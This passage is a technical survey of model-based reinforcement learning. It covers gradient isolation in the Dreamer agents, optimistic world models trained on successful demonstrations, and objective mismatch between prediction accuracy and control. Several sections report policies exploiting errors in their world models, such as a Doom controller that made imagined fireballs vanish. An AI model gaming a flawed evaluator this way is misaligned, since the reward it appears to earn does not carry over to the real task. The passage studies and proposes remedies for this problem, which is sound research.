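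Hafner and colleagues also set the output weights of the reward model and the critic to zero at the start of training. With random weights, these networks could predict large rewards before the agent had any evidence of them, which delayed learning.

### The critic's route into the world model

In the first two Dreamer agents, the critic learned only from imagined outcomes and changed only its own parameters. DreamerV3 adds a second critic loss, with a weight of 0.3, on sequences from stored experience. This loss trains the critic to predict the sum of the rewards the agent received and the imagined returns that follow. Hafner and colleagues added it to improve value estimates in environments where rewards are hard to predict.

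This loss can also train the encoder and the dynamics model. The agent computes latent states for the stored sequences while it trains the world model, and the critic's error passes back through those states unless the programmer adds a stop-gradient. PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the guide to TorchRL's public implementation, describes the critic's loss as part of the JAX code that DreamerV3's developers maintain. According to the guide, the critic's loss trains the latent representation as long as the world-model loss returns states with their gradients attached.

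According to PyTorch's *DreamerV3ModelLoss*, the option `detach_output` is on by default, which cuts the gradient from the critic to the world model. The critic can train the representation only if users turn this option off. PyTorch's *DreamerV3ValueLoss* leaves the gradient on its inputs, so whether the critic's gradient reaches the world model depends on `detach_output`, and the default settings isolate the world model more than turning the option off does. With the option on or off, the latent states are detached before imagination begins, so neither the policy's loss nor the critic's imagined loss reaches the world model.

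One experiment in the 2023 paper removes value prediction's influence on the latent state, which confirms that the influence is present by default. On 14 varied tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value gradients together or the image gradients. They found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on image reconstruction, as DreamerV2's had. They contrasted this with earlier algorithms that depend mostly on reward and value prediction, including MuZero, whose model learns without reconstructing images. They expected the finding to allow later versions to pretrain on data without rewards.

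### Masking and freezing in Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 does begin with such data. It learned to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building with blocks, from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and never played the real game during training. New experience could correct the earlier agents' false predictions, but Dreamer 4's policy had to rely on whatever the model had learned from the recordings.

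Hafner and colleagues trained it in three phases.

1. **Learn to predict video.** The tokenizer learned to compress images and rebuild them, and its parameters then stayed fixed. The transformer learned to predict the compressed images from earlier ones and from the player's actions. This phase used no rewards.
2. **Learn to predict rewards and human actions.** New heads learned to predict both from the recordings, for a given task such as "mine a diamond". The transformer kept learning too, with the video loss still switched on.
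3. **Learn to earn reward.** The policy practised in imagined play, which updated only the policy head and the value head.

Most of what the model learns seems to come from video without the players' actions. Hafner and colleagues trained one model with actions for all 2,541 hours of video and another with actions for only 100 of those hours. The second model followed actions almost as accurately as the first, achieving 85 per cent of its improvement on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another.

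In the second phase, the transformer has to make predictions about both the world and the task. Each token it works on is a list of numbers that represents something such as an image patch or an action. A step called attention lets each token take in information from other tokens. Hafner and colleagues added agent tokens, which carry the task and feed the policy and reward heads. Agent tokens can attend to all the others, but a mask prevents the others from attending to them. Hafner and colleagues call this "crucial for avoiding causal confusion", because the task should affect what happens only through the agent's actions.

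If half the recordings labelled "mine a diamond" ended with the player finding one, while almost no others did, a model that could use the label would learn to expect diamonds whenever the task was to find them. An agent with that task would then find diamonds in imagination however badly it dug. The model's expectations would depend on the agent's goal, even though every loss had measured only the accuracy of predictions. A similar mistake can occur without a label. Oasis, another model of Minecraft, filled in large structures after a player had placed only a few blocks.

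The mask prevents information about the task from reaching the video predictions, whereas a stop-gradient blocks only gradients. Even with the mask, the losses for rewards and actions send gradients into the transformer, because the agent tokens use information from the image tokens and all the tokens share the transformer's weights. In the second phase, the transformer therefore receives gradients from predicting rewards and imitating people, and the video loss has to stay on to preserve what the model learned in the first phase.

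Hafner and colleagues also chose different recordings to train different parts of the agent. Half the training sequences were a uniform sample, and half were sequences in which the player accomplished one of the tasks. They applied the imitation loss only to the successful half and the video loss only to the uniform half, "to avoid optimistic generations". If the door example used the same mixture, the door would be open in 50 per cent of the uniform sequences and 100 per cent of the successful ones. A dynamics model trained on both would predict a 75 per cent chance that the door is open, and the agent would go to the door instead of the corridor. A stop-gradient would not prevent this error, as with the replayed trips in the previous section.

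The third phase freezes the transformer, so even accurate prediction gradients can't update it, and nothing the policy does can change the model. Training only the heads still improved the agent considerably. Before this phase, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 16.9 per cent of 1,000 test games and never found a diamond. Afterwards, it made the pickaxe in 29.0 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. The test games took place in the real Minecraft, so the improvement carried over from imagined training to the actual game.

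According to a footnote in the paper, training the whole transformer during the third phase instead helps slightly more but takes more computation, and the losses for video, rewards and human actions then have to stay on "to preserve their functions". This is the same compromise as in the lion example, because the policy's objective changes the parameters that make predictions and the other losses limit the damage.

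The damage would probably differ from that in the lion example, where the policy side could raise value directly by lowering the belief that a lion was present. Dreamer 4's policy loss uses only whether each imagined action turned out better or worse than expected, and treats that result as fixed. Its gradient changes the transformer to make better actions more likely, but doesn't directly make the predicted outcomes more favorable. Predictions could still get worse, because the same weights produce them, but the errors need not be biased toward favorable outcomes. Hafner and colleagues don't report how much accuracy the model would lose without the losses that protect it.

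### Stop-gradients that do other jobs

Many stop-gradients in the Dreamer agents serve purposes other than keeping reward out of the world model. Those in the two KL losses let the designer set separate rates for moving the forecast toward the encoder and the encoder toward the forecast. DreamerV2 introduced this technique, with weights of 0.8 for the forecast and 0.2 for the encoder, because an untrained dynamics model would otherwise pull the encoder toward poor forecasts. The technique raised scores on 44 of the 55 Atari games and lowered them on 6. Without it, the average score relative to human records fell from 0.25 to 0.16, a much larger drop than stopping reward gradients caused.

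Other stop-gradients keep the critic's targets fixed. Suppose the critic gives state A a value of 5 and the next state, B, a value of 10, with no reward in between and no discounting. The squared error is (5 − 10)² = 25. With a stop-gradient around the 10 and a step size of 0.1, A's value rises to 6. Without the stop-gradient, B's value would also fall to 9, moving toward A's even though nothing that happened at A is evidence that B is worth less.

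DreamerV2 even uses a stop-gradient to open a path for gradients. Its latent state consists of discrete choices, and choosing one option at random has no useful slope. The code therefore passes on

sample + probabilities − sg(probabilities).

The last two terms cancel on the forward pass and leave the sample. On the backward pass, the stopped term contributes nothing, so the gradient reaches the encoder as though the agent had passed on the probabilities instead of the sample. The number of stop-gradients in this code is therefore a poor measure of how isolated the world model is.

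A stop-gradient can also help to prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every observation the same latent state. Collapse is a particular risk for agents that drop the image decoder and learn by predicting their own future latent states. Suppose the encoder represents an open door as +w and a shut door as −w, and the door is equally likely to be open or shut. The best forecast is then 0, and the squared error is w² either way. The gradient of this error with respect to w is 2w, so training shrinks w towards 0, where the forecasts are perfect but the latent state contains no information about the door.

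With a stop-gradient around the target, the error is still w² but its slope with respect to w is zero, so it doesn't train the encoder either to discard information about the door or to keep it. Another part of the training has to make the encoder keep that information, and in the first three Dreamer agents, reconstructing the image does this. Collapse can happen in an agent that has no rewards, so the stop-gradient that guards against it does not protect against wishful thinking.

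### What Dreamer blocks and what it admits

The lion example shows why it can be safe to let the critic's error into the encoder when it is not safe to let the policy's gradient in. In that example, the policy's gradient raised the critic's value of −z by pushing the belief z down from 0.8, away from the truth of 1. If the critic instead learns to predict the return the agent received, which was −1, the squared error is (1 − z)². Its slope of −0.4 moves z up to 0.84, the same step toward the truth that the observation loss produced.

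Dreamer lets the second type of gradient into the world model and blocks the first. In all four versions, reward prediction changes the dynamics model, and in the first three it also changes the encoder. In DreamerV3, value prediction on stored experience changes the world model too, provided that gradients can flow through the latent states. The gradient for raising reward changes only the policy in every version, unless someone chooses to train Dreamer 4's whole transformer in the third phase. Mete and colleagues' optimistic version of DreamerV3 deliberately lets this gradient change the world model.

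Value prediction is a less reliable training signal than reward prediction because part of its target is an estimate. The agent actually receives its rewards, but DreamerV3's value targets include imagined returns, which the world model and the critic produce. If those returns are too high and the target for the lion is −0.5 instead of −1, the error becomes (0.5 − z)² and z falls from 0.8 to 0.74. The critic would normally reduce much of the error by changing its own parameters, and the image loss would still pull z toward 1. But some of the overestimate in the imagined returns could still affect the encoder, even though every loss involved is a prediction loss.

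Reward also affects the world model through the agent's behaviour. In the first three versions, the policy determines where the agent goes, and the model learns from what the agent finds there. An agent that has learned to take the corridor stops visiting the door, so its model gets no new evidence about how often the door is open.

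## Errors that a stop-gradient does not prevent

A policy that can't change its world model can still exploit the model's errors. Suppose the model overestimates the reward of some plans and underestimates that of others at random, with no overall bias. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward will tend to pick one whose reward the model overestimates. *RENEW* (2026) describes this problem, called model exploitation, as a policy finding transitions that the learned dynamics model gets wrong and using them to reach high predicted returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

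### How a search finds the errors

Suppose an agent compares ten plans, each with a true value of 0. The model misjudges each plan by an independent error from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is right on average, but the agent acts only on the highest one. For n plans, the expected value of the highest prediction is

∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

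where φ(x) is the density of an error of size x, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 errors are all smaller.

| Plans compared | Expected prediction for the best-looking plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0 |

The agent might also have a safe plan that is worth 1 and that the model judges correctly. With one misjudged alternative, the agent wrongly rejects the safe plan 16 per cent of the time and earns 0.84 on average. With ten alternatives, it rejects the safe plan 82 per cent of the time and earns 0.18. With a hundred, it almost never picks the safe plan. The model is equally accurate in each case, and the agent does worse only because it searches over more plans.

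Searching still helps if the plans differ enough in true value. If true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of ten plans has, on average, a predicted value of 2.18 and a true value of 1.09, so half of the predicted value is error.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina et al., 2026) points out that scoring more candidate actions makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Imagining each action several times and averaging the results reduces the noise from random sampling, but it doesn't solve this problem because the model repeats its mistakes every time.

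Even small errors in the world model can mislead the agent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its policy continuously, such a reversal always exists unless the model ranks every policy correctly or ranks them all equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't remove the problem. However, the reversal may be small, and a given search may not find it.

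### A policy that learned to beat its model

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a well-known demonstration using a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a model to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die. They then evolved a small controller to survive inside the finished model. Evolution tries variants and keeps the better ones, so this step computed no gradients.

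The controller still exploited flaws in the model. In some imagined games, it moved in ways that stopped the monsters from ever firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks less reliable by raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
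| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, slightly better than the controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores. Exploitation by the controller doesn't fully explain this result. At a temperature of 0.1, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so a random policy would probably have survived in the model too. The vanishing fireballs are clearer evidence of exploitation, because they depended on how the controller moved.

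In a more recent experiment, described in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used no reward in training. They froze the encoder and trained the dynamics model only to predict the next latent state. They used the goal only during planning, when gradient descent adjusted a sequence of actions to bring the predicted final state closer to the goal. They then ran the plans in a simulator and measured the "model-simulator gap", the true distance from the goal minus the predicted distance. In a maze task, the predicted distance shrank as planning continued, but the true distance didn't, so the gap grew.

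A planner that sampled many action sequences and refined the best ones showed almost no gap with the same model. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that gradient descent moves more easily into states unlike the training data. They tried two ways of retraining the model. Adding the planner's own trajectories, corrected by the simulator, did not improve gradient-based planning. Training on small changes to states and actions, chosen to make the model's predictions as bad as possible, let gradient-based planning match or beat the sampling planner in a tenth of the time. This second method also made the predicted distance vary more smoothly with the actions, which addresses the problem of unreliable slopes that Jordan and Jacobs noticed in 1989.

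### Models that have mostly seen success

Robot models can also be too optimistic because they often learn from recordings of people completing tasks, with few failures. In the door example, a model trained only on successful trips always predicted an open door. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result: if the data contain only one action for each situation, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the outcomes just as well as one that uses it.

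*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 versions of robot and video models for this error. The researchers altered successful actions so that the actions should fail, for example by weakening the robot's grip, and scored how well each model's video showed the failure. For the smaller version of a model called DreamDojo, further training on mostly successful recordings raised the task completion score from 14 to 92 but cut the failure score from 48.7 to 23.1. The larger version scored 12.8 for failures even before this training.

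Xu and colleagues ran altered actions in a simulator to confirm which ones failed. A model with extra training on its original data still gave 80 per cent of 484 failures a value above 0.5, where success is close to 1. It barely distinguished failures from the matching successes, with average values of 0.602 and 0.605. They then trained four models on additional failures and successes they had run, and the share of failures valued above 0.5 fell to between 30 and 43 per cent. On a real robot arm, similar training reduced success-like predictions for failing actions from 27 to 10 out of 30.

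Reducing optimism doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. On one group of tasks, Xu and colleagues' retrained model gave high values to only 2.5 per cent of failures, but it also judged 99.4 per cent of successes to be failures. Better predictions didn't reliably improve control either. Average task success in the main simulated tests was 96.6 per cent with the added failures and 96.8 per cent without them. In a simulated kitchen, training on altered grasps reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 out of 30 attempts to 17.

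*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) collected broader data by letting a robot play with objects unattended for up to eight hours at a time. It compared a model trained on six hours of play with one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. The two predicted successful actions about equally well, with image errors of 0.082 and 0.084, but the play model predicted missed grasps better, with an error of 0.066 against 0.080. The most common error in the comparison models was "hallucinated success".

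Yin and colleagues also trained policies inside the models. In the model built from demonstrations, the policy exploited failures that the model didn't predict, and its real success rate fell. Training inside the play model raised real success rates by up to 65 per cent. A model trained on people playing freely with the objects also had varied data, but it was the worst at predicting how well policies would do, perhaps because the people's actions were too unlike the policies' own.

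Biased predictions also make weak policies look better than they are. In tests by *DreamTrue* (2026), a line fitted to the baseline models' predictions gave a success rate of 8.7 per cent for a policy that never succeeds. Training on alternative actions and their outcomes cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

New real experience can correct some of this optimism, but an agent may never try a good plan that its model underrates. Control theorists study this difficulty as closed-loop identification.

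### Ensembles, penalties and short rollouts

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately, usually on the same data. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are thin, so a planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement from a plan's average predicted value. Suppose three models predict values of 4, 2 and 0 for an unfamiliar plan, and all predict 1 for a familiar one. The unfamiliar plan has the higher average, 2, but its predictions have a standard deviation of 1.63. Subtracting this leaves 0.37, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. If all three models had made the same mistake and predicted 2 for the unfamiliar plan, there would be no penalty and the agent would choose it.

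According to *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), the method MOPO trains its policy with an uncertainty penalty of this kind, while MOReL discourages the policy from entering uncertain regions. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), Spieler and Behnke use an ensemble of value functions in a planner that follows gradients. Their penalty is the average predicted value times the standard deviation times 0.01, so it grows with the size of the task's rewards. In an appendix, they report only a small difference between predicted and actual returns on one task. They credit this to a short planning horizon and to replanning at every step.

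Errors accumulate in an imagined rollout because each prediction starts from the previous one, so short rollouts help. *WoVR* (2026) starts its rollouts near critical moments, such as when a robot is about to make contact, so that the model doesn't have to predict a long approach first.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how far ahead an agent can safely look. Let δ be the largest error in the model's probability for any next-step event, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The designer wants to rule out cases where the model and the real environment prefer different policies, each by more than ε. This is guaranteed if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no greater than

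H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. DreamerV3's γ of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, which would require an error below about 0.000009. This is a worst-case guarantee, so an agent with a less accurate model may still plan well.

*SAFER* (2026) notes that these remedies, by keeping the agent where its model is reliable, give up any improvement that lies outside that region.

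### When uncertainty is the wrong warning

A model can confidently predict a disaster, so uncertainty isn't always a good proxy for danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this with a simulated robot crossing an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner minimised the distance to its goal plus a risk penalty. With no penalty, 26 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Penalising uncertainty, measured by disagreement within an ensemble, raised this to 34 per cent.

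Disagreement was high where the robot's next state was hard to predict, while collisions happened near obstacles. The correlation between disagreement and collisions was below 0.15. The penalty on disagreement therefore pushed the robot toward predictable routes, some of which ran close to obstacles. Penalising a small predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1 per cent, while a network that learned from past collisions cut them to 14 per cent.

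Without the risk penalty, nothing in Wang's planner penalized collisions. The experiment shows that an uncertainty penalty is a poor substitute for a collision penalty, but it doesn't show that uncertainty penalties fail to prevent model exploitation. Wang limits the finding to partially observed tasks with hard constraints, and reports that uncertainty penalties work more sensibly in smooth, fully observed tasks.

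Kim and colleagues object more directly that generative models can be confident even far from their training data. Their method instead checks how often the data contain the actions the planner proposes. It accepts a plan only if the plan's predicted advantage over each alternative exceeds an allowance for model error and missing data. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, the decisions it accepted fell short of the best available action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Where data are missing, the method collects new recordings, because videos generated by the model add no evidence about the world.

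| Remedy | What it protects | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | the model's parameters, from the policy's objective | the planner can exploit ordinary errors |
| Uncertainty penalty | the choice of plan | the models may share a confident mistake, and the agent may avoid good new plans |
| Short rollouts | predictions, from accumulated error | a single step can be wrong, and later rewards depend on the critic |
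| Broader data | coverage of actions and outcomes | the planner can still reach situations outside the data |

*GroundedDream* (2026) combines two of these protections. It aligns a robot's world model with recordings of real actions, then freezes the model before policy learning begins.

### Telling a leak from exploitation

A designer can find out why an agent is too optimistic by comparing predicted returns with actual returns, first for random actions and then for plans the planner chose. In the example with ten plans, the average error is 0 for a plan picked at random and 1.54 for the chosen plan, a difference that indicates exploitation. A reward-maximisation leak also distorts predictions for actions the planner did not choose. In the door example with a bonus of k = 1, the model overrates the door by 0.207 even if the agent tries it at random.

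A model can also be optimistic about random actions because its data is biased towards success, or because it has a fault like the one that stopped Ha and Schmidhuber's monsters from firing. The designer can distinguish these causes from a leak by retraining the model on the same data with the reward-maximisation gradient blocked.

| Cause of the optimism | Random actions | Chosen plans | Chosen plans after blocking the gradient |
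|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximisation leak | too optimistic | too optimistic | less optimistic |
| Model exploitation | little bias on average | too optimistic | still too optimistic |
| Success-biased data | too optimistic | too optimistic | still too optimistic |

Tests with random actions can miss a leak. A robot arm that moves at random will rarely pick up a cup, so predicted and actual rewards may both be close to zero. Slightly altered versions of successful actions, like those in *MiraBench*, are a better test for such tasks. A leak may also affect mainly the states the policy imagines, which would make it look like exploitation until the designer blocks the gradient. After retraining, the planner has to choose its plans again. The old plans exploited the old model's errors, so the new model might score them correctly and still overrate the plans the planner would choose now.

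## Objective mismatch: why accurate prediction may not give good control

A world model's errors reduce the agent's reward only when they affect the actions its planner or policy chooses. Training the model only on prediction gives it no information about which errors those will be. If the model is too small to predict everything accurately, like the model with one parameter for two doors, it may use its limited capacity to predict the pattern of the carpet and get the door wrong. This is the main argument against completely isolating the world model from reward. Researchers call the problem objective mismatch, because training optimizes the model for accurate predictions while the designer judges the agent by the reward it earns.

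In principle, a sufficiently accurate model avoids the problem. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a standard guarantee. Let ε be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of next states and the model's, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the policy that collected the data, the error in the predicted return is at most

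√2 · γ · √ε / (1 − γ)².

With DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, no return can exceed 333, so the guarantee is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.0000045 nats. A model with limited capacity may never become that accurate, even with unlimited data.

### Likelihood and reward in two simulated tasks

The term "objective mismatch" comes from Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied cartpole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, and half-cheetah, in which a simulated robot runs. Their agent, PETS, trains neural networks to predict the next state, using a loss that does not depend on reward. At every step, it searches for actions with high predicted reward.

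They trained 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models. They compared each model's average reward over ten trials with its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Models that gave a higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward. The trend weakened as the test data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on data spread over the whole space.

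Part of this result is unsurprising, because the agent rarely visits most of the state space and accuracy there hardly affects its reward. The comparison is evidence against judging a model's usefulness by its accuracy over the whole state space, but much weaker evidence against judging it by its accuracy in the states the agent visits.

Lambert and colleagues also tested cartpole controllers at each stage of model training. With probabilistic networks trained on evenly spread data, reward peaked at a very different point in training from where prediction error was lowest. Reward later fell, although error on held-out data was still slowly decreasing after 500 passes through the training data.

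In a third experiment, they deliberately damaged a good cartpole model, with which the controller had earned a reward of 176. They used an evolutionary search to adjust the network's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, so that the controller would earn less, with a large penalty if the model's likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the plans made with the original and damaged models looked much the same except for one brief peak.

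The experiment by Lambert and colleagues shows that models with similar likelihood scores can produce good or bad controllers. Because they searched for a harmful model, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. The result is also a reason for caution about training a model on reward. If a reward objective can change the model this much without lowering its likelihood, a designer can't rely on the prediction loss to prevent the change or even reveal it.

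Some of the mismatch is unrelated to reward. Training usually scores one step at a time, whereas a planner uses long rollouts in which errors accumulate. When Lambert and colleagues computed likelihood on unbroken stretches of a trajectory instead of shuffled single steps, it correlated more closely with reward. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) trained models on multi-step sequences with a strictly proper score that grows only linearly for large errors, so that a single outlier can't dominate an update. This improved long-range predictions over one-step likelihood training across 18 dynamical systems. They measured prediction, not control, but their method trains the model without any influence from reward.

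To reduce the mismatch, Lambert and colleagues weighted each training example by a factor that shrank exponentially with its distance from an expert trajectory. On cartpole, this helped when data were scarce, but results varied more with larger datasets. Training only on examples very close to the expert's path made control worse, because the model failed when the agent strayed from that path. The method also requires knowing a good trajectory in advance.

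They considered weighting states by their reward instead, which needs no expert. But this would make the model accurate near the goal and give little weight to the states on the way there, which can matter a great deal to a decision even if they aren't rewarding.

### Weighting errors by their effect on value

In 2017, Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning, which scores a model by how much its errors change the estimated value of the next state. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the loss as the average, over situations and actions, of

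(E_true[V(s′)] − E_model[V(s′)])².

Here s′ is the next state and V is the value function. The first term is the expected value under the true dynamics, and the second is the expected value under the model.

If an open door is worth 1 and a shut door 0, the loss is (p − q)², where p is the true chance that the door is open and q is the predicted chance. The loss is lowest when q = p. If the carpet's colour doesn't affect value, the model can predict any colour without increasing the loss.

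Reversing the sign of every value leaves this loss unchanged, so the loss can't favour predictions of good outcomes. The same reversal changes a bonus for predicted value, as the door example showed. Reversing the signs is therefore a convenient test of whether a method concentrates on errors that matter or pushes predictions toward favourable outcomes.

The agent doesn't know the true value function while it is learning the model. The 2017 method therefore used whichever value function in a class made the model's error largest. This works well for linear value functions, but finding that function is difficult with neural networks. In 2018, Farahmand proposed using the critic's current estimate instead.

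The critic's value estimate can lead the model to a false prediction. Suppose the true next position is 1, and the critic values position x at −x². If the model predicts −1, the two positions have the same value, so the loss, which is the squared difference between their values, is zero. If the critic then changes its estimate to −(x − 2)², the true position is worth −1 and the predicted one −9, and the loss rises to 64. Early in training, a model may also predict states far from any the agent has visited, where the critic's output is arbitrary but can match the correct value by chance.

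Voelcker and colleagues' method, VaGraM, approximates the value function near each observed next state by a straight line. If several numbers describe the state, the value error is then roughly the sum of each number's prediction error times the slope of the value in that direction. Errors can still cancel. With slopes of 3 and 1, errors of 1 and −3 give 3 − 3 = 0. VaGraM prevents this by squaring each term before adding them:

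loss = Σᵢ (∂V/∂sᵢ)² (ŝᵢ − s′ᵢ)²,

where ŝ is the predicted next state and s′ the observed one. The same errors now give 9 + 9 = 18. The result is an ordinary squared prediction error, except that each number has a weight equal to the square of its slope.

In the example with positions, both versions of the critic have a slope of size 2 at the true position. VaGraM's loss for a prediction m is therefore 4(m − 1)² before and after the critic changes, and its only minimum is at the true position, m = 1. VaGraM is more stable early in training because it uses the critic only at states the agent has observed. If the critic's slopes are wrong there, training emphasises the wrong details but still pulls the prediction toward what happened. A slope of exactly zero removes this pull, but Voelcker and colleagues say that rarely happens at more than a few points.

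In random environments, VaGraM can make biased predictions because its weights depend on the observed next state. Suppose a ball lands at 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the value function has a slope of 1 at 0 and 2 at 1. The weights are the squared slopes, 1 and 4, so the best single prediction is 0.8 instead of the true average of 0.5. Flipping the sign of every value would leave the weights unchanged, so the bias favours outcomes where value changes steeply, whether they are good or bad. VaGraM's derivation assumes that transitions have little randomness, which keeps this bias small.

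Voelcker and colleagues first compared three losses on a pendulum task: the original value-aware loss, VaGraM, and ordinary squared error. With a linear model, all three were stable, and the original value-aware loss gave the smallest value errors. With a small neural network, the original loss worked for the first value function but diverged rapidly once the value function changed. VaGraM and squared error reached almost the same solution.

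They then tested control on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

| Change to the task or model | Ordinary likelihood training | VaGraM |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sized network | return of about 3,200 | about the same |
| Two small hidden layers | failed to stabilise the robot | kept almost its original performance |
| 5 irrelevant inputs added | close to the original return | close to the original return |
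| 15 irrelevant inputs added | much lower return | clearly higher than likelihood training |
| 20 irrelevant inputs added | not consistently stable | not consistently stable |

The gains appeared when the model lacked the capacity to predict everything, which is when reweighting should matter. The last row shows that the method depends on the critic. With 20 irrelevant inputs, the critic couldn't learn from the available data which inputs mattered, so its slopes were a poor guide for reweighting.

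### Remedies that reweight and remedies that reward good news

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on objective mismatch and sorted their methods into four groups. The groups are based on how the methods work, so they don't correspond exactly to the distinction between reweighting and optimism.

| Group | What it does | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution correction | corrects for differences between the training data and the situations the policy will meet | usually reweighting, but one method favours high returns |
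| Control as inference | trains model and policy together, as if the agent had already observed success | usually optimistic |
| Value equivalence | trains the model to give correct values | no built-in optimism, and some versions are deliberately pessimistic |
| Differentiable planning | sends the error in a final objective back through the planner | tolerates errors that don't harm that objective |

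Most distribution-correction methods give more weight to data that resemble the current policy's experience. One of them, TOM, estimates how often the current policy would produce each stored transition. In its developers' tests, TOM did significantly better than VaGraM in all but one environment. Knowing which states the policy visits may therefore be at least as useful as knowing how steeply value changes there.

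A method called DAM belongs to the same group but weights each sequence of events by its return. Its ideal model is tilted toward high returns in the same way as the one in *Mismatched No More*, which raised the probability of an open door from one-half to two-thirds when the returns were 2 for open and 1 for shut. DAM's policy objective then multiplies each return by the true probability divided by the model's, so an open door counts as 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and a shut door as 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. Every imagined trip gives the true average of 1.5, so random sampling adds no noise. DAM's developers found this correction crucial to the method's performance.

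Most control-as-inference methods, including *Mismatched No More*, also bias the model toward good outcomes. One of them, VMBPO, multiplies each true probability by e^V, the exponential form of the reward bonus. RAMBO, a value-equivalence method, does the opposite by fitting the data while lowering the predicted value of what the policy does. This protects an agent that can't collect new experience to correct overly optimistic predictions.

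Some differentiable planners train the model to increase the reward that the agent actually receives. This differs from raising predicted reward, because a falsely high prediction brings no reward by itself. In the example with the door and the corridor, training on actual reward discourages a belief of 0.7, which sends the agent to the worse route. But it doesn't favor the true value of 0.5 over 0.1, because both lead to the better route, so the model can remain badly wrong as long as the agent makes the right decision.

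### The debate over evaluation in 2026

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that researchers who build video world models have run into objective mismatch again without using the tools developed for it. The paper arranges tests on a scale from L0 to L7. L0 tests whether a video looks realistic, L4 tests whether changing an action changes the outcome correctly, and L7 tests whether using the model improves decisions.

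In a review of about forty works on using world models to train, test or guide policies, the most common evidence was the accuracy of predicted recordings and the final success of a policy. Policy success is relevant to control, but it also depends on the reward model, the data and the training method. Only about a dozen works checked whether the model ranked policies correctly. Almost none measured model exploitation by comparing predicted with real value for plans optimised against the model.

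The WorldArena benchmark ranked models by the visual quality of their videos and by their usefulness for tasks such as planning, and the two rankings differed. Another benchmark, RoboWM-Bench, found that video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the actions shown. Yu and colleagues accept visual quality as a fair test for a model that only has to generate video, but they object to using it as evidence that a model will support good decisions.

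*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives an extreme example. A cart can move left to a small reward or right toward a larger one, but a wall blocks the path to the right-hand reward. The world model is a program that matches the true dynamics except that it omits the wall. To pass a test, its predictions must match every transition in a set of random trips to within 10⁻⁹.

If a random trip touches the wall with probability r, the chance that N independent trips all miss it is (1 − r)^N. For one wall position, r was 0.0114, so a test of 40 trips would miss the flaw 63 per cent of the time. About 400 trips would reduce this to 1 per cent. But the planner headed straight for the larger reward and got stuck against the wall in all 20 trials. It planned the same impossible route at every step and earned 0.02 on average, compared with 17.77 for a planner that used the true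 dynamics.

Aguilar Martín built the task to expose this failure, so it is weak evidence of how common such flaws are. A flaw like this would also be easier to detect in a smooth neural network, because a large error at the wall would spread to nearby states, where a test might catch it. But the problem also arose without handwritten programs. When language models wrote the programs from sampled trips, every sample without a wall contact led to a program that passed the test and misled the planner. When the sample included contacts, GPT-5.x wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts on the cart and a similar pendulum task.

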